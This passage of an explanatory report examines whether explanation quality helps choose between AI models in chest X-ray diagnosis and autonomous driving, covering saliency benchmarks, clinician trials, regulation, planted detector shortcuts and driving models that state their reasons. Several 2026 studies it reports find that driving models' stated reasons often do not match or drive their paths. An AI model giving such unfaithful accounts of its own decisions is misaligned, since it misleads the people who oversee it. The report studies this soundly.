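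To claim that one architecture has better explanations than another, the hospital would need to train each with several random seeds, because a single run may be unusually good or bad. If it is only choosing between two finished classifiers, it will deploy those exact weights and doesn't need to know how another run would have turned out, unless the vendor later retrains the model. Explainers such as RISE and SmoothGrad also involve randomness, so the hospital should run them more than once even on a finished model.

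Finally, the uncertainty has to reflect the number of independent people, not the number of images. Ten X-rays of one patient, or a thousand video frames of one driver, largely repeat the same information. With $n$ images, $m$ images per person and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for images of the same person, the number of independent images they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

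Suppose a developer has 600 images, 20 from each of 30 drivers, and scores for images of the same driver have a correlation of 0.5. The 600 images then provide about as much information as 57 independent ones, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 600 were independent would be about three times too narrow. Poolpol and colleagues kept each patient's scans together when they divided the data, but they calculated their intervals per scan. Because each scan shows one breast, a patient can count twice.

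A simple remedy is to calculate the difference between A's and B's scores for every image, then draw patients at random, with replacement, keeping each patient's images together. Repeating the draw a few thousand times shows how much the average difference varies. Because both models explain the same images, the effects of images that are difficult for both largely cancel out, so the interval for the difference is often narrower than the two separate intervals suggest. To support a claim about architectures, the developer also has to draw training runs at random, and with only three runs per architecture the interval will be rough however many patients there are.

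## What does explanation quality add in medical imaging?

Radiologists can mark where many diseases appear on an image, so medical imaging is one of the few fields in which developers can score heatmaps against expert opinion. A hospital can score heatmaps before it chooses a classifier, or show them to clinicians next to each prediction. Trials with clinicians have mostly tested the second use, and their results don't directly apply to the first.

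### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

The usual reference point is CheXlocalize, a public set of expert masks for chest X-rays. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) created it in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* to measure how closely saliency maps match radiologists' marks. Two radiologists drew reference masks for ten findings. Three others marked the same findings independently, and their marks were scored the same way as the maps. Their scores provide a human benchmark for how well the maps can reasonably be expected to do.

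Saporta and colleagues tested seven explainers, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, on networks trained to detect these findings. They turned each map into a region by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. Like Viviano and colleagues, they divided the region's overlap with the reference mask by the total area they cover together, a metric called intersection over union (IoU). Their second metric, the hit rate, is the same as the pointing game. The two metrics can give very different results. On one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the map had an IoU of only 0.078 but counted as a hit because its highest-valued pixel fell inside the mask.

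Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it was still well below the radiologists. These figures come from the July 2022 version of the study, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Finding | Grad-CAM's IoU, relative to the radiologists' | Grad-CAM's hit rate, relative to the radiologists' |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 26.6% lower (18.1 to 35.0) | 29.4% lower (15.0 to 43.2) |
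| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower (59.1 to 87.5) | 65.9% lower (35.3 to 91.7) |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 56.1% higher (42.7 to 69.4) | not significantly higher |

The averages hide large differences between findings. Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists for five findings and a significantly higher one for two, consolidation and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). A plausible reason for the consolidation result is that consolidation has blurred edges, so two radiologists who agree that it is there will still draw different outlines. A coarse heatmap is unlikely to find consolidation better than a radiologist does.

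The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. Size matters partly because the same position error lowers IoU more for a small lesion. If a lesion is a square 10 pixels wide and the map highlights a square of the same size 5 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 50 pixels and the combined area is 150, so the IoU is 0.33. For a lesion 40 pixels wide, the same error gives an overlap of 1,400 pixels, a combined area of 1,800 and an IoU of 0.78. But a 5-pixel error by a radiologist lowers IoU just as much, so the metric alone can't explain why the maps fell further behind on small findings. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains at least part of the difference.

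A network that classifies a finding well can also localize it poorly. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had a ROC AUC of 0.969, one of the highest of the ten, but an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. The network may have recognized these patients by something other than the device, or Grad-CAM may be too coarse to follow a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the explainer causes poor localization.

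Two features of the study matter when choosing a model this way. The maps matched the masks better when the network was more confident, so they are probably least reliable on the doubtful cases, where a clinician would most want help. The main comparison also covers only X-rays on which the network correctly found the condition. This is a fair way to test the explanation method, but it leaves out false alarms, which are hard to include in any localization score because a healthy X-ray has no diseased region to mark. The score therefore will not show whether classifier B raises false alarms because of the letter at the border.

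### What newer models have changed

*MedicalPatchNet* (2026) comes close to the hospital's situation, with two models that tie on accuracy but differ in their maps. It describes a network that cuts a chest X-ray into patches, classifies each patch separately and combines the results. The network had a ROC AUC of 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary EfficientNet-B0. On the CheXlocalize masks, its hit rate was 0.485, against 0.376 for the EfficientNet with Grad-CAM.

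The comparison varies both the model and the explanation method, so EfficientNet might have scored better with a method other than Grad-CAM. The patch design removes much of the usual doubt about the new network's own score, because its map shows the patch results from which the network computes its prediction. If the map highlights the border, the border contributed to the prediction. However, the patch design also prevents the network from comparing distant parts of an image, so it can't compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest. The hit rate of 0.485 means that the map's highest point missed the finding more than half the time.

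Image-and-text models make explanations easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Such a model can answer a question about an X-ray and draw a box around the finding, and a developer can score the box against an expert's. But the box is another output, so it shows only that the model can locate the finding when asked. The model may have based its diagnosis on something else. The 2026 test described earlier gives more direct evidence of what the model used, by blacking out the radiologist's box and checking whether the answer changes. The brain MRI study also suggested that training can improve localization without improving faithfulness.

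### Do heatmaps help clinicians catch a bad model?

The best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), used a deliberately biased model. Clinicians read written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and each saw nine cases.

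Six of the cases came with a model's predictions, some from a standard model and some from one with a systematic bias. Chance decided which clinicians also saw heatmaps: 226 did and 231 did not. Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it moved from there:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

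Heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. An improvement of 7 points would have restored more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. Still, the best estimate is that clinicians with heatmaps did much worse with the biased model than with no model at all.

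University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps visibly highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians apparently didn't recognize this as a warning or didn't act on it.

This result is evidence against relying on clinicians to notice a bad model, but it is much weaker evidence about scoring heatmaps before purchase. A program that compared these heatmaps with masks of the lungs might have flagged the biased model, at least where it highlighted bones outside the lungs. Ribs cross the lungs on an X-ray, so a map that highlighted ribs could still score fairly well. If clinicians can't be expected to catch such a model at the bedside, rejecting it earlier becomes more important. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether an explanation score would screen out such a model.

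### Other trials with clinicians

Few studies of this kind are rigorous. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added. The second gain, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not significant and could have come from looking at the scans again.

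Another study surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. Because it collected only opinions, it can't show that the explanations led to better decisions. High trust isn't necessarily good either, since the clinicians in the biased-model trial would have done better if they had trusted the model less.

A third study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did better than two kinds of saliency map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not hold for radiologists.

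Explanations may also help users little more than simpler information about the model does. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study with 121 participants, everyone received a model's advice. One group also saw figures on the model's performance, another saw how much each feature had contributed, and the third saw example cases. Sensitivity, the share of infected patients whom participants correctly identified, was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when a traditional scoring rule was used instead of the model.

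### Do faithful explanations help people more?

A developer might hope to skip such trials by choosing the explainer with the best faithfulness score. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), found that this doesn't work. They recruited 1,150 people online and measured whether explanations helped them predict what a classifier would answer. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The utility of an explainer is the average, over the three rounds, of

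$$\frac{\text{accuracy of people who learned with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who learned without them}}$$

A utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The classifiers distinguished wolves from huskies (partly by the background), two families of leaves, and two species of fox:

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
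| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot when the classifier relied on the background. In the second round, people who had learned with its maps correctly predicted 85.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 66.2% for those without maps. No explainer helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues compared the explainers' usefulness with their faithfulness, as measured by deletion, and found a weak relationship that may even be negative. Some of the least useful explainers had some of the best deletion scores. With only six explainers per task, the strength of the relationship is very uncertain, but there is no sign that a good deletion score predicts usefulness.

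Their explanation for the foxes is that a saliency map shows which part of the image the classifier used but not what it detected there. If the two species differ mainly in ear shape, people learn very little from a map that highlights the ears. Many tasks in medical imaging are like this. A benign lesion and a malignant one can be in the same place and differ in outline or texture. A classifier that interprets the outline correctly and one that mistakes an artifact inside the lesion for a sign of cancer could have the same heatmap and localization score.

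The wolf test is the more encouraging case for the hospital, because its shortcut had a clear location in the image, as does a letter at the border of an X-ray. But Colin and colleagues tested members of the public on everyday images. They also compared explanation methods for a given classifier, so the study can't show whether people would use the maps to pick the better of two classifiers.

### The cost of masks

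Suppose the hospital wants to score classifiers A and B with its own X-rays. For each X-ray, it subtracts B's localization score from A's. If these differences have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference $d$ at the 5% level is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $d = 0.05$, this comes to 196 patients. If two radiologists each need five minutes to draw a mask on each X-ray, they will spend about 33 hours in total on a single finding. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as long. The values of $\sigma$ and the drawing time are assumptions, but they show why researchers often have few masks and why small differences in localization are rarely worth measuring.

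Public collections can reduce the cost. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, describes VinDr-CXR, a collection of 18,000 X-rays on which experts drew boxes around 22 types of finding. Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines but less precise. A tube 3 pixels wide running diagonally across a box of 100 × 100 pixels covers only about 4% of it, so a map could fall entirely inside the box and still miss the tube. Public X-rays also can't reveal a shortcut that exists only at the hospital, such as its own side markers. A vendor may also have already trained its classifier on them.

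### Disagreement and findings without a location

The consolidation result shows that scores are harder to interpret when experts disagree. If a second radiologist's outline has an IoU of only 0.5 with the reference mask, an IoU of 0.45 for a heatmap may be about as good as can be expected, and a difference of 0.02 between two models could depend on which radiologist drew the masks. The hospital should have a second expert mark at least some of the X-rays and check whether A still scores higher than B with that expert's masks.

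Some conditions have no region to mark. Saporta and colleagues left out pneumonia because doctors diagnose it from the patient's symptoms and tests as well as from the X-ray. The hospital has the same problem because its two classifiers detect pneumonia. It could score the maps against masks of consolidation or other cloudy areas in the lungs, but these also occur in other diseases, so the score would measure a slightly different task from the one the classifiers perform.

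Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a map that highlights the ribs at the edge of the chest may show legitimate evidence, even though the ribs lie outside a mask drawn around the heart. For such a condition, the hospital can learn more from editing the image than from measuring localization.

### Products with hidden weights

A hospital that buys a classifier often can't inspect its weights. Without them, it can't use plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM or randomization tests. It can still use explainers that need only inputs and outputs, such as RISE and Occlusion. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (2026) adds SHAP and LIME, which also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

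Running a commercial product this many times can take a long time. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet-50. With that many masks, scoring two classifiers on 200 X-rays takes 3.2 million predictions, or 37 days at one second per prediction. The hospital can use fewer masks, but the maps will be noisier. Some products may report only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" instead of a probability. Each prediction then carries less information, so the hospital would need even more of them.

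If the product comes with its own heatmaps, the hospital doesn't have to generate any, but the vendor has chosen the explainer. Two vendors will probably choose different explainers, which makes their localization scores hard to compare. The hospital can still test each vendor's heatmaps by editing the highlighted areas, which requires only a few predictions per image and no access to the weights.

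### What regulators require in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A vendor therefore can't avoid FDA review by adding heatmaps.

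The FDA's most relevant document is a draft. It covers a device's whole life, including its user interface, data and risks, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. It also recommends what developers should include when they apply to market a device, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its "B-list" of documents the agency intends to publish if it has the resources. FDA guidance is not binding even when final.

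Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the agency expects developers to describe the model's architecture openly, test the model on representative populations, address bias early and monitor performance after the device is on the market. These expectations concern performance and documentation, and the summary mentions no measure of explanation quality.

The FDA published guiding principles on transparency in June 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators. They call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic, or how it reached a result. The words "when available" allow for models that nobody can explain well, and the principles include no test of whether an explanation is accurate.

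The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on how developers can get planned changes to a model authorized in advance. A vendor with such a plan can retrain its classifier within agreed limits without a new application. Retraining can change what a model relies on even if its accuracy stays the same, so a hospital that chose classifier A based on its heatmaps would have to score the retrained version as well.

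### What regulators require in the European Union

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with understanding the output of high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

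Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to override the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Heatmaps could help a vendor meet these requirements, but the Act doesn't require them. The biased-model trial would also make it hard to argue that heatmaps alone make oversight effective.

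Most medical imaging software counts as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, are high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the rule.

The requirements don't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, and to a separate list of uses that includes biometric identification from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 13 and 14. One reason the European Union gives for the delay is that technical standards were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

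Three details could change what a hospital gets in 2028. The Commission can limit the application of several articles, including 13 and 14, where medical device law already provides equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. According to Taylor Wessing, a proposed revision of the device rules would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. And a classifier already on the market before August 2028 must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital that buys A or B today may therefore use it for years before either article applies to it.

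The AI Act requires vendors to declare accuracy figures in the instructions, but neither it nor these FDA documents call for an explanation score. Technical standards could still add such a requirement, but scores depend so much on the explainer and the metric that vendors could easily meet a fixed minimum by choosing both favourably. For now, a hospital that wants an explanation score has to request it in its contract with the vendor or measure it on its own X-rays.

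## What does explanation quality add in driving?

Explanations of driving models are mostly useful before or after the drive, to developers who compare or debug models, to auditors and to crash investigators. A radiologist can study a heatmap before deciding, but a car has to act at once. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested an NVIDIA driving model that makes a new plan ten times a second. Nobody can read a heatmap that quickly, even if a program could draw one in time.

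In driving, a detector draws boxes around many objects at once, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a planner outputs the path the car should follow. Before drawing a heatmap, someone has to decide which output it should explain. Because the models work on video, the evidence for a decision may be in an earlier frame.

### Heatmaps for detected objects

Most explainers need a single number to explain, such as the probability of pneumonia. A detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes, each with a position and a probability for every kind of object. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that RISE can be adapted to detectors but explains only the category, not the position. A car needs both, because it should respond differently to a pedestrian on the pavement and one in the road.

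Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended RISE to detectors under the name D-RISE. The user first picks a target, which is a box with a label. Like RISE, the program then hides random parts of the image, typically with 5,000 different masks, and runs the detector on each masked image. It compares every candidate box $j$ with the target $t$:

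$$s(t, j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor is the IoU of the two boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$. The second measures how similar their class probabilities $P_t$ and $P_j$ are, and $O_j$ is the detector's confidence that box $j$ contains any object. The highest similarity among all candidate boxes is the mask's weight, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks.

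Suppose the target is a pedestrian. If a mask hides a patch of sky, the best candidate might have factors of 0.95, 1.0 and 0.9, which multiply to a weight of 0.86. If a mask hides the pedestrian's legs, the factors might be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, for a weight of 0.36. Masks that leave the legs visible therefore get more weight, so the legs appear bright in the heatmap.

The target can be an object that the detector missed. If a detector misses a pedestrian, a developer can draw the box by hand and see which pixels come closest to producing it. In one published example, the detector missed a backpack but the heatmap highlighted its straps, so the network had apparently picked up useful features and lost the object at a later stage. This also helps to compare two detectors fairly, because a developer can make heatmaps for the same box with both, even if only one of them found it. The comparison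 still isn't perfect, because some detectors, including Faster R-CNN, have no separate confidence $O_j$, and D-RISE leaves this factor out of its formula for them.

On an older graphics processor, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image to explain the detections of YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for those of Faster R-CNN. A car at 50 km/h travels almost a kilometre in 70 seconds. Faster chips won't soon make D-RISE quick enough to use while driving, since 5,000 detector runs of one millisecond each would still take five seconds. It is fast enough for an audit, where 1,000 images would take about 19 hours with YOLOv3.

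Petsiuk and colleagues also planted a shortcut in YOLOv3's training images by putting a coloured dot on one corner of every box that contained a fire hydrant or a stop sign. On ordinary images, the detector's average precision (a standard accuracy measure) fell by a relative 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When they moved the dot onto the background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the heatmap highlighted the dot.

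Averaging heatmaps gave the most useful result for finding unsuspected shortcuts. The researchers cropped every detected hydrant, with some of its surroundings, from its heatmap, scaled the crops to the same size and averaged them. The corner with the dot stood out in the average, so a developer could notice it without already suspecting a dot. The method only works if the shortcut is in the test images and always has about the same position relative to the object.

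They also showed online workers heatmaps from YOLOv3 and from a smaller version, for 242 objects that both had detected correctly. The workers preferred YOLOv3's heatmap in 50.2% of cases and the smaller version's in 27.4%. But YOLOv3's average precision was 55.3% and the smaller version's was 33.1%, so a developer would not need heatmaps to choose between them.

### What should a driving decision depend on?

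The obvious reference mask for a detected object is its outline, though this is imperfect because detectors legitimately use context. For example, the heatmaps for skis highlighted the poles. A decision such as braking has no obvious mask, because someone must first decide which objects in the scene were reasons to brake.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found that existing labels didn't solve this problem. They examined DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with notes on key objects and decisions, and most samples had no single removable object that a driving model would name as its reason. So they built masks of the objects named in the short reasons that the tested models write before they output a path. A program extracted each object's name, a detector found the object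 in the first frame where it was visible, and a segmentation program followed its outline through the later frames of each camera. People then checked and corrected the masks. For one model, this produced 1,332 masks for only 157 objects.

These masks show the objects a model named, which may not be the ones it should have used. A heatmap that matches such a mask shows only that two explanations agree, and both could still be wrong about the model. An expert would have to choose the objects for a localization score. Scenes with several good reasons to stop, like a person on the crossing and a ball in the street, would need a mask that covers all of them and a metric that doesn't lower a model's score for using only one. If the right decision is to keep going because the road is empty, there is no object to mark.

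Editing the video avoids some of these difficulties. Manalu and colleagues removed the named objects with a program that also erases shadows and reflections, which is a much better edit than a black patch. Five people rated the results an average of 4.61 out of 5 for realism and completeness. The researchers also rejected edits that left traces, such as the red glare of a tail light after the car was removed.

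### Causal confusion

Many driving models learn by imitation, training on recordings of a human driver to predict what the driver did. This creates a kind of shortcut with no close equivalent in X-rays, because the driver's actions change what the camera records next.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain it with a brake light on the dashboard. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, while model B sees only the road. In the recordings, the light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so it predicts braking almost perfectly. Model A learns to brake when the light is on, and model B learns to brake for pedestrians. Both predict the recorded driver well. On the road, however, model A has to brake before the light can come on, and it is waiting for the light.

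The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues cite driving results that fit the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had trained two networks of the same design in a realistic video game. One also received the car's past positions:

| Network | Error on held-out recordings (low is good) | Distance driven (high is good) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
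| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

A developer who chose by error on held-out recordings would have picked the network that crashed more often. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. It is strong evidence against choosing by that error alone, but the collision counts vary a lot, and the figures don't show what that network relied on. In a more controlled experiment with the video game Pong, the researchers printed the previous action on the screen, and a network trained this way predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

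Heatmaps could probably reveal reliance on the brake light, since the light has a fixed place in the image and a developer could compare the heatmap with a mask of the pedestrian. Covering the dashboard and checking whether the car still brakes would be simpler. Reliance on past positions is harder to detect with a heatmap, because a network that copies its previous action may infer that action from how the whole scene moved between frames, so no region of the image would stand out.

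De Haan and colleagues' own remedy chooses between models by how they drive. They describe the scene by $n$ separate factors and train one network that can work with any subset of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

$X$ contains the factors, and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which of them the network may see. Setting an entry to zero hides that factor, so $G$ is an explanation that can't be wrong about what was hidden. With $n$ factors there are $2^n$ possible lists, which is more than a million for 20 factors, so the program tries only some of them. It records how well the network drives with each one, fits a simple formula that predicts the result from the list, and keeps the list with the best predicted result. Alternatively, it can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most from one list to another.

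The method needs inputs that are already separated into factors, and camera pixels are not. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the method was demonstrated in simplified environments to which the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. Still, the selection step also works for other driving models. If two planners predict recorded drivers' actions equally well, a developer can let both drive in a simulator before looking at any explanation.

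### Does pruning improve the explanations?

Computers in cars have limited power, so developers often prune their networks by removing the weights that seem to matter least. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) claims that pruning also makes a network's explanations clearer and more faithful. If so, explanation quality would be a reason to choose the smaller of two networks.

The researchers trained networks to recognize traffic signs using an American collection of 7,855 marked signs of 47 types and a German collection of more than 50,000 images of 43 types. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, and with three kinds of pruning. Two kinds removed about 20% of the individual weights, and the third removed 10% of each layer in whole units such as filters. They pruned some networks before training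 and others afterwards, and gave some of those pruned afterwards 50 more passes over the training images to recover.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The ranges cover the three kinds of pruning:

| Training | American signs, VGG-16 | American signs, ResNet-18 | German signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 98.3 | 99.2 or 99.9 |
| Adversarial | 97.5 | 84.2 | 98.6 or 99.2 |
| Pruned before training | 91.3–94.5 | 95.1–97.1 | 94.4–99.5 |
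| Pruned afterwards | 93.8–94.8 | 89.1–97.9 | 96.9–99.9 |
| Pruned afterwards, then trained further | 94.9–95.4 | 96.8–99.4 | 98.1–99.9 |

With VGG-16 on the American signs, every pruned network was less accurate than the ordinary network. The best made nearly twice as many errors (4.6% against 2.4%), and the worst made more than three times as many. On the German signs, the study gives two different accuracies for the ordinary network, so it is unclear whether the best pruned networks were more accurate. The ResNet-18 that reached 99.4% was more accurate than the one trained the ordinary way, but it also had 50 extra training passes.

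Suwal and colleagues measured two properties of the saliency maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For sparseness, they used the Gini index and subtracted the ordinary network's score from the pruned network's. Pruning after training changed the score by at most 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.03 for ResNet-18. Pruning before training made the VGG-16 maps for the American signs less sparse in every case, by between 0.04 and 0.25. The researchers concede that the index shows no real gain, but argue that the pruned networks' maps look clearer and follow the outline of the pedestrian on a sign. That may be true of the printed examples, but they didn't ask any users, and an edge detector would also produce maps that follow outlines.

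Suwal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the most important pixels first, fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, and records how fast accuracy falls. Unlike ROAR, it needs no retraining. On the American signs, accuracy fell faster for most of the pruned networks than for the ordinary one, which they take as evidence of more faithful maps. On the German signs, the curves of the ordinary and pruned networks overlapped. The study gives these results only as curves, with no summary number or margin of error.

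A pruned network may also lose accuracy faster because it has fewer weights to spare, whichever pixels are missing. To rule this out, the researchers would need to remove pixels in random order for each network and compare the curves, but they describe no such control. They interpret the ordinary ResNet-18's almost flat curve as evidence of unfaithful maps, but it could also mean that the network recognizes a sign from whatever part is left, as with the field in the aerial photograph.

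Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They expect pruning to make maps more faithful by making gradients smaller, but smaller gradients alone can't improve either score. Halving every gradient, for example, changes neither the order of the pixels nor the Gini index.

In earlier research, Tan found that removing the least important neurons from a finished network could make its explanations collapse even when its predictions stayed the same. A developer may have good reasons to deploy a pruned network, such as speed, but the evidence that its explanations are better is weak, and it is clearly less accurate on the American signs.

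### Models that state their reasons

Newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they output a path. A passenger or an investigator can read this sentence much more easily than a heatmap. But it may not explain the path, and several studies from 2026 tested in two ways whether it does.

One way to judge a driving model's explanations is to check whether they match its path. Manalu and colleagues took all scenes in which a model's reason mentioned a move to the left or right, and checked on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path went the stated way in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, tested on a different collection of recorded drives, did no better than chance, with matches in 59 of 121 scenes for R1 and 71 of 155 for version 1.5.

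The Alpamayo figures probably exaggerate the mismatch. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the stated reason was to "nudge left", but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The road curved to the right, and the car did move left within its lane. A test that looks only at the end of the path would count this as a contradiction. AutoVLA may also have an advantage because it receives driving instructions, which can influence both the words and the path.

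The other way is to change the words and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues replaced "nudge left" with "nudge right", for example, and measured how far the path moved on average. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with what happened when they blanked out the cameras:

$$\text{effect of meaning} = \frac{d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}}{d_{\text{blank cameras}}}$$

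For Alpamayo 1.5, the effect was 0.64 metres out of 3.28, or 19%. For AutoVLA, it was 10% on the same drives, while deleting all the text had an effect of 26%. AutoVLA seems to depend more on having some text than on the text's content.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, used both kinds of test in a simulator, with the two Alpamayo versions and another model, ORION. ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep its speed matched its driving best. But a text that made ORION slow down had almost the same effect when the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense. The original text moved ORION's predicted position three seconds later back by 0.44 metres, and the shuffled text moved it back by 0.43 metres. A text that just repeated the word "depicts" moved it back by 0.85 metres. The meaning did matter with Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty road, a text about a stopped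 car made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which may have made it depend more on the text than it would on real roads.

The two kinds of test rank the models in nearly opposite orders:

| Test | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated direction matches the path (Manalu and colleagues) | 89% | too few scenes | 49% | 46% |
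| Stated speed change matches the driving, range over situations (Nguyen and colleagues) | not tested | 74–100% | 40–100% | 13–100% |
| Effect of rewriting the decision (Manalu and colleagues) | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |

The first and third rows use the same recorded drives for every model except ORION, which Manalu and colleagues tested on DriveLM scenes. A developer would prefer AutoVLA or ORION if the text should describe the path, and Alpamayo 1.5 if it should influence the path. Some of Alpamayo's low matches in the simulator are harmless because the model still generated instructions to slow down when the car was already crawling.

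A strong influence isn't always desirable either. If the text describes a blocked road as clear, a safe car should ignore it and brake for what the cameras show. A weak effect in these tests could mean that the model makes little use of the text in general, or that it gives more weight to the images when the two conflict. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) takes the first view and calls the stated reasons "functionally decorative". It gave two driving models texts that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths hardly differed as long as the models had the camera images or the car's past motion.

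Removing objects gave a more encouraging result. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named, the model's new reason no longer mentioned that object. The stated reasons therefore depend on the images, although the model's new path didn't always follow its new reason.

### Do mismatches predict unsafe driving?

For choosing a model, it matters less whether words and path match than whether a mismatch is a sign of danger. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of a reason and a path from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged them by hand. They found 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the images didn't support what the text claimed. Among the 100 pairs with a reliable reason, the results were as follows:

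| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path doesn't match the reason | 7 | 19 |
| Path matches the reason | 2 | 72 |

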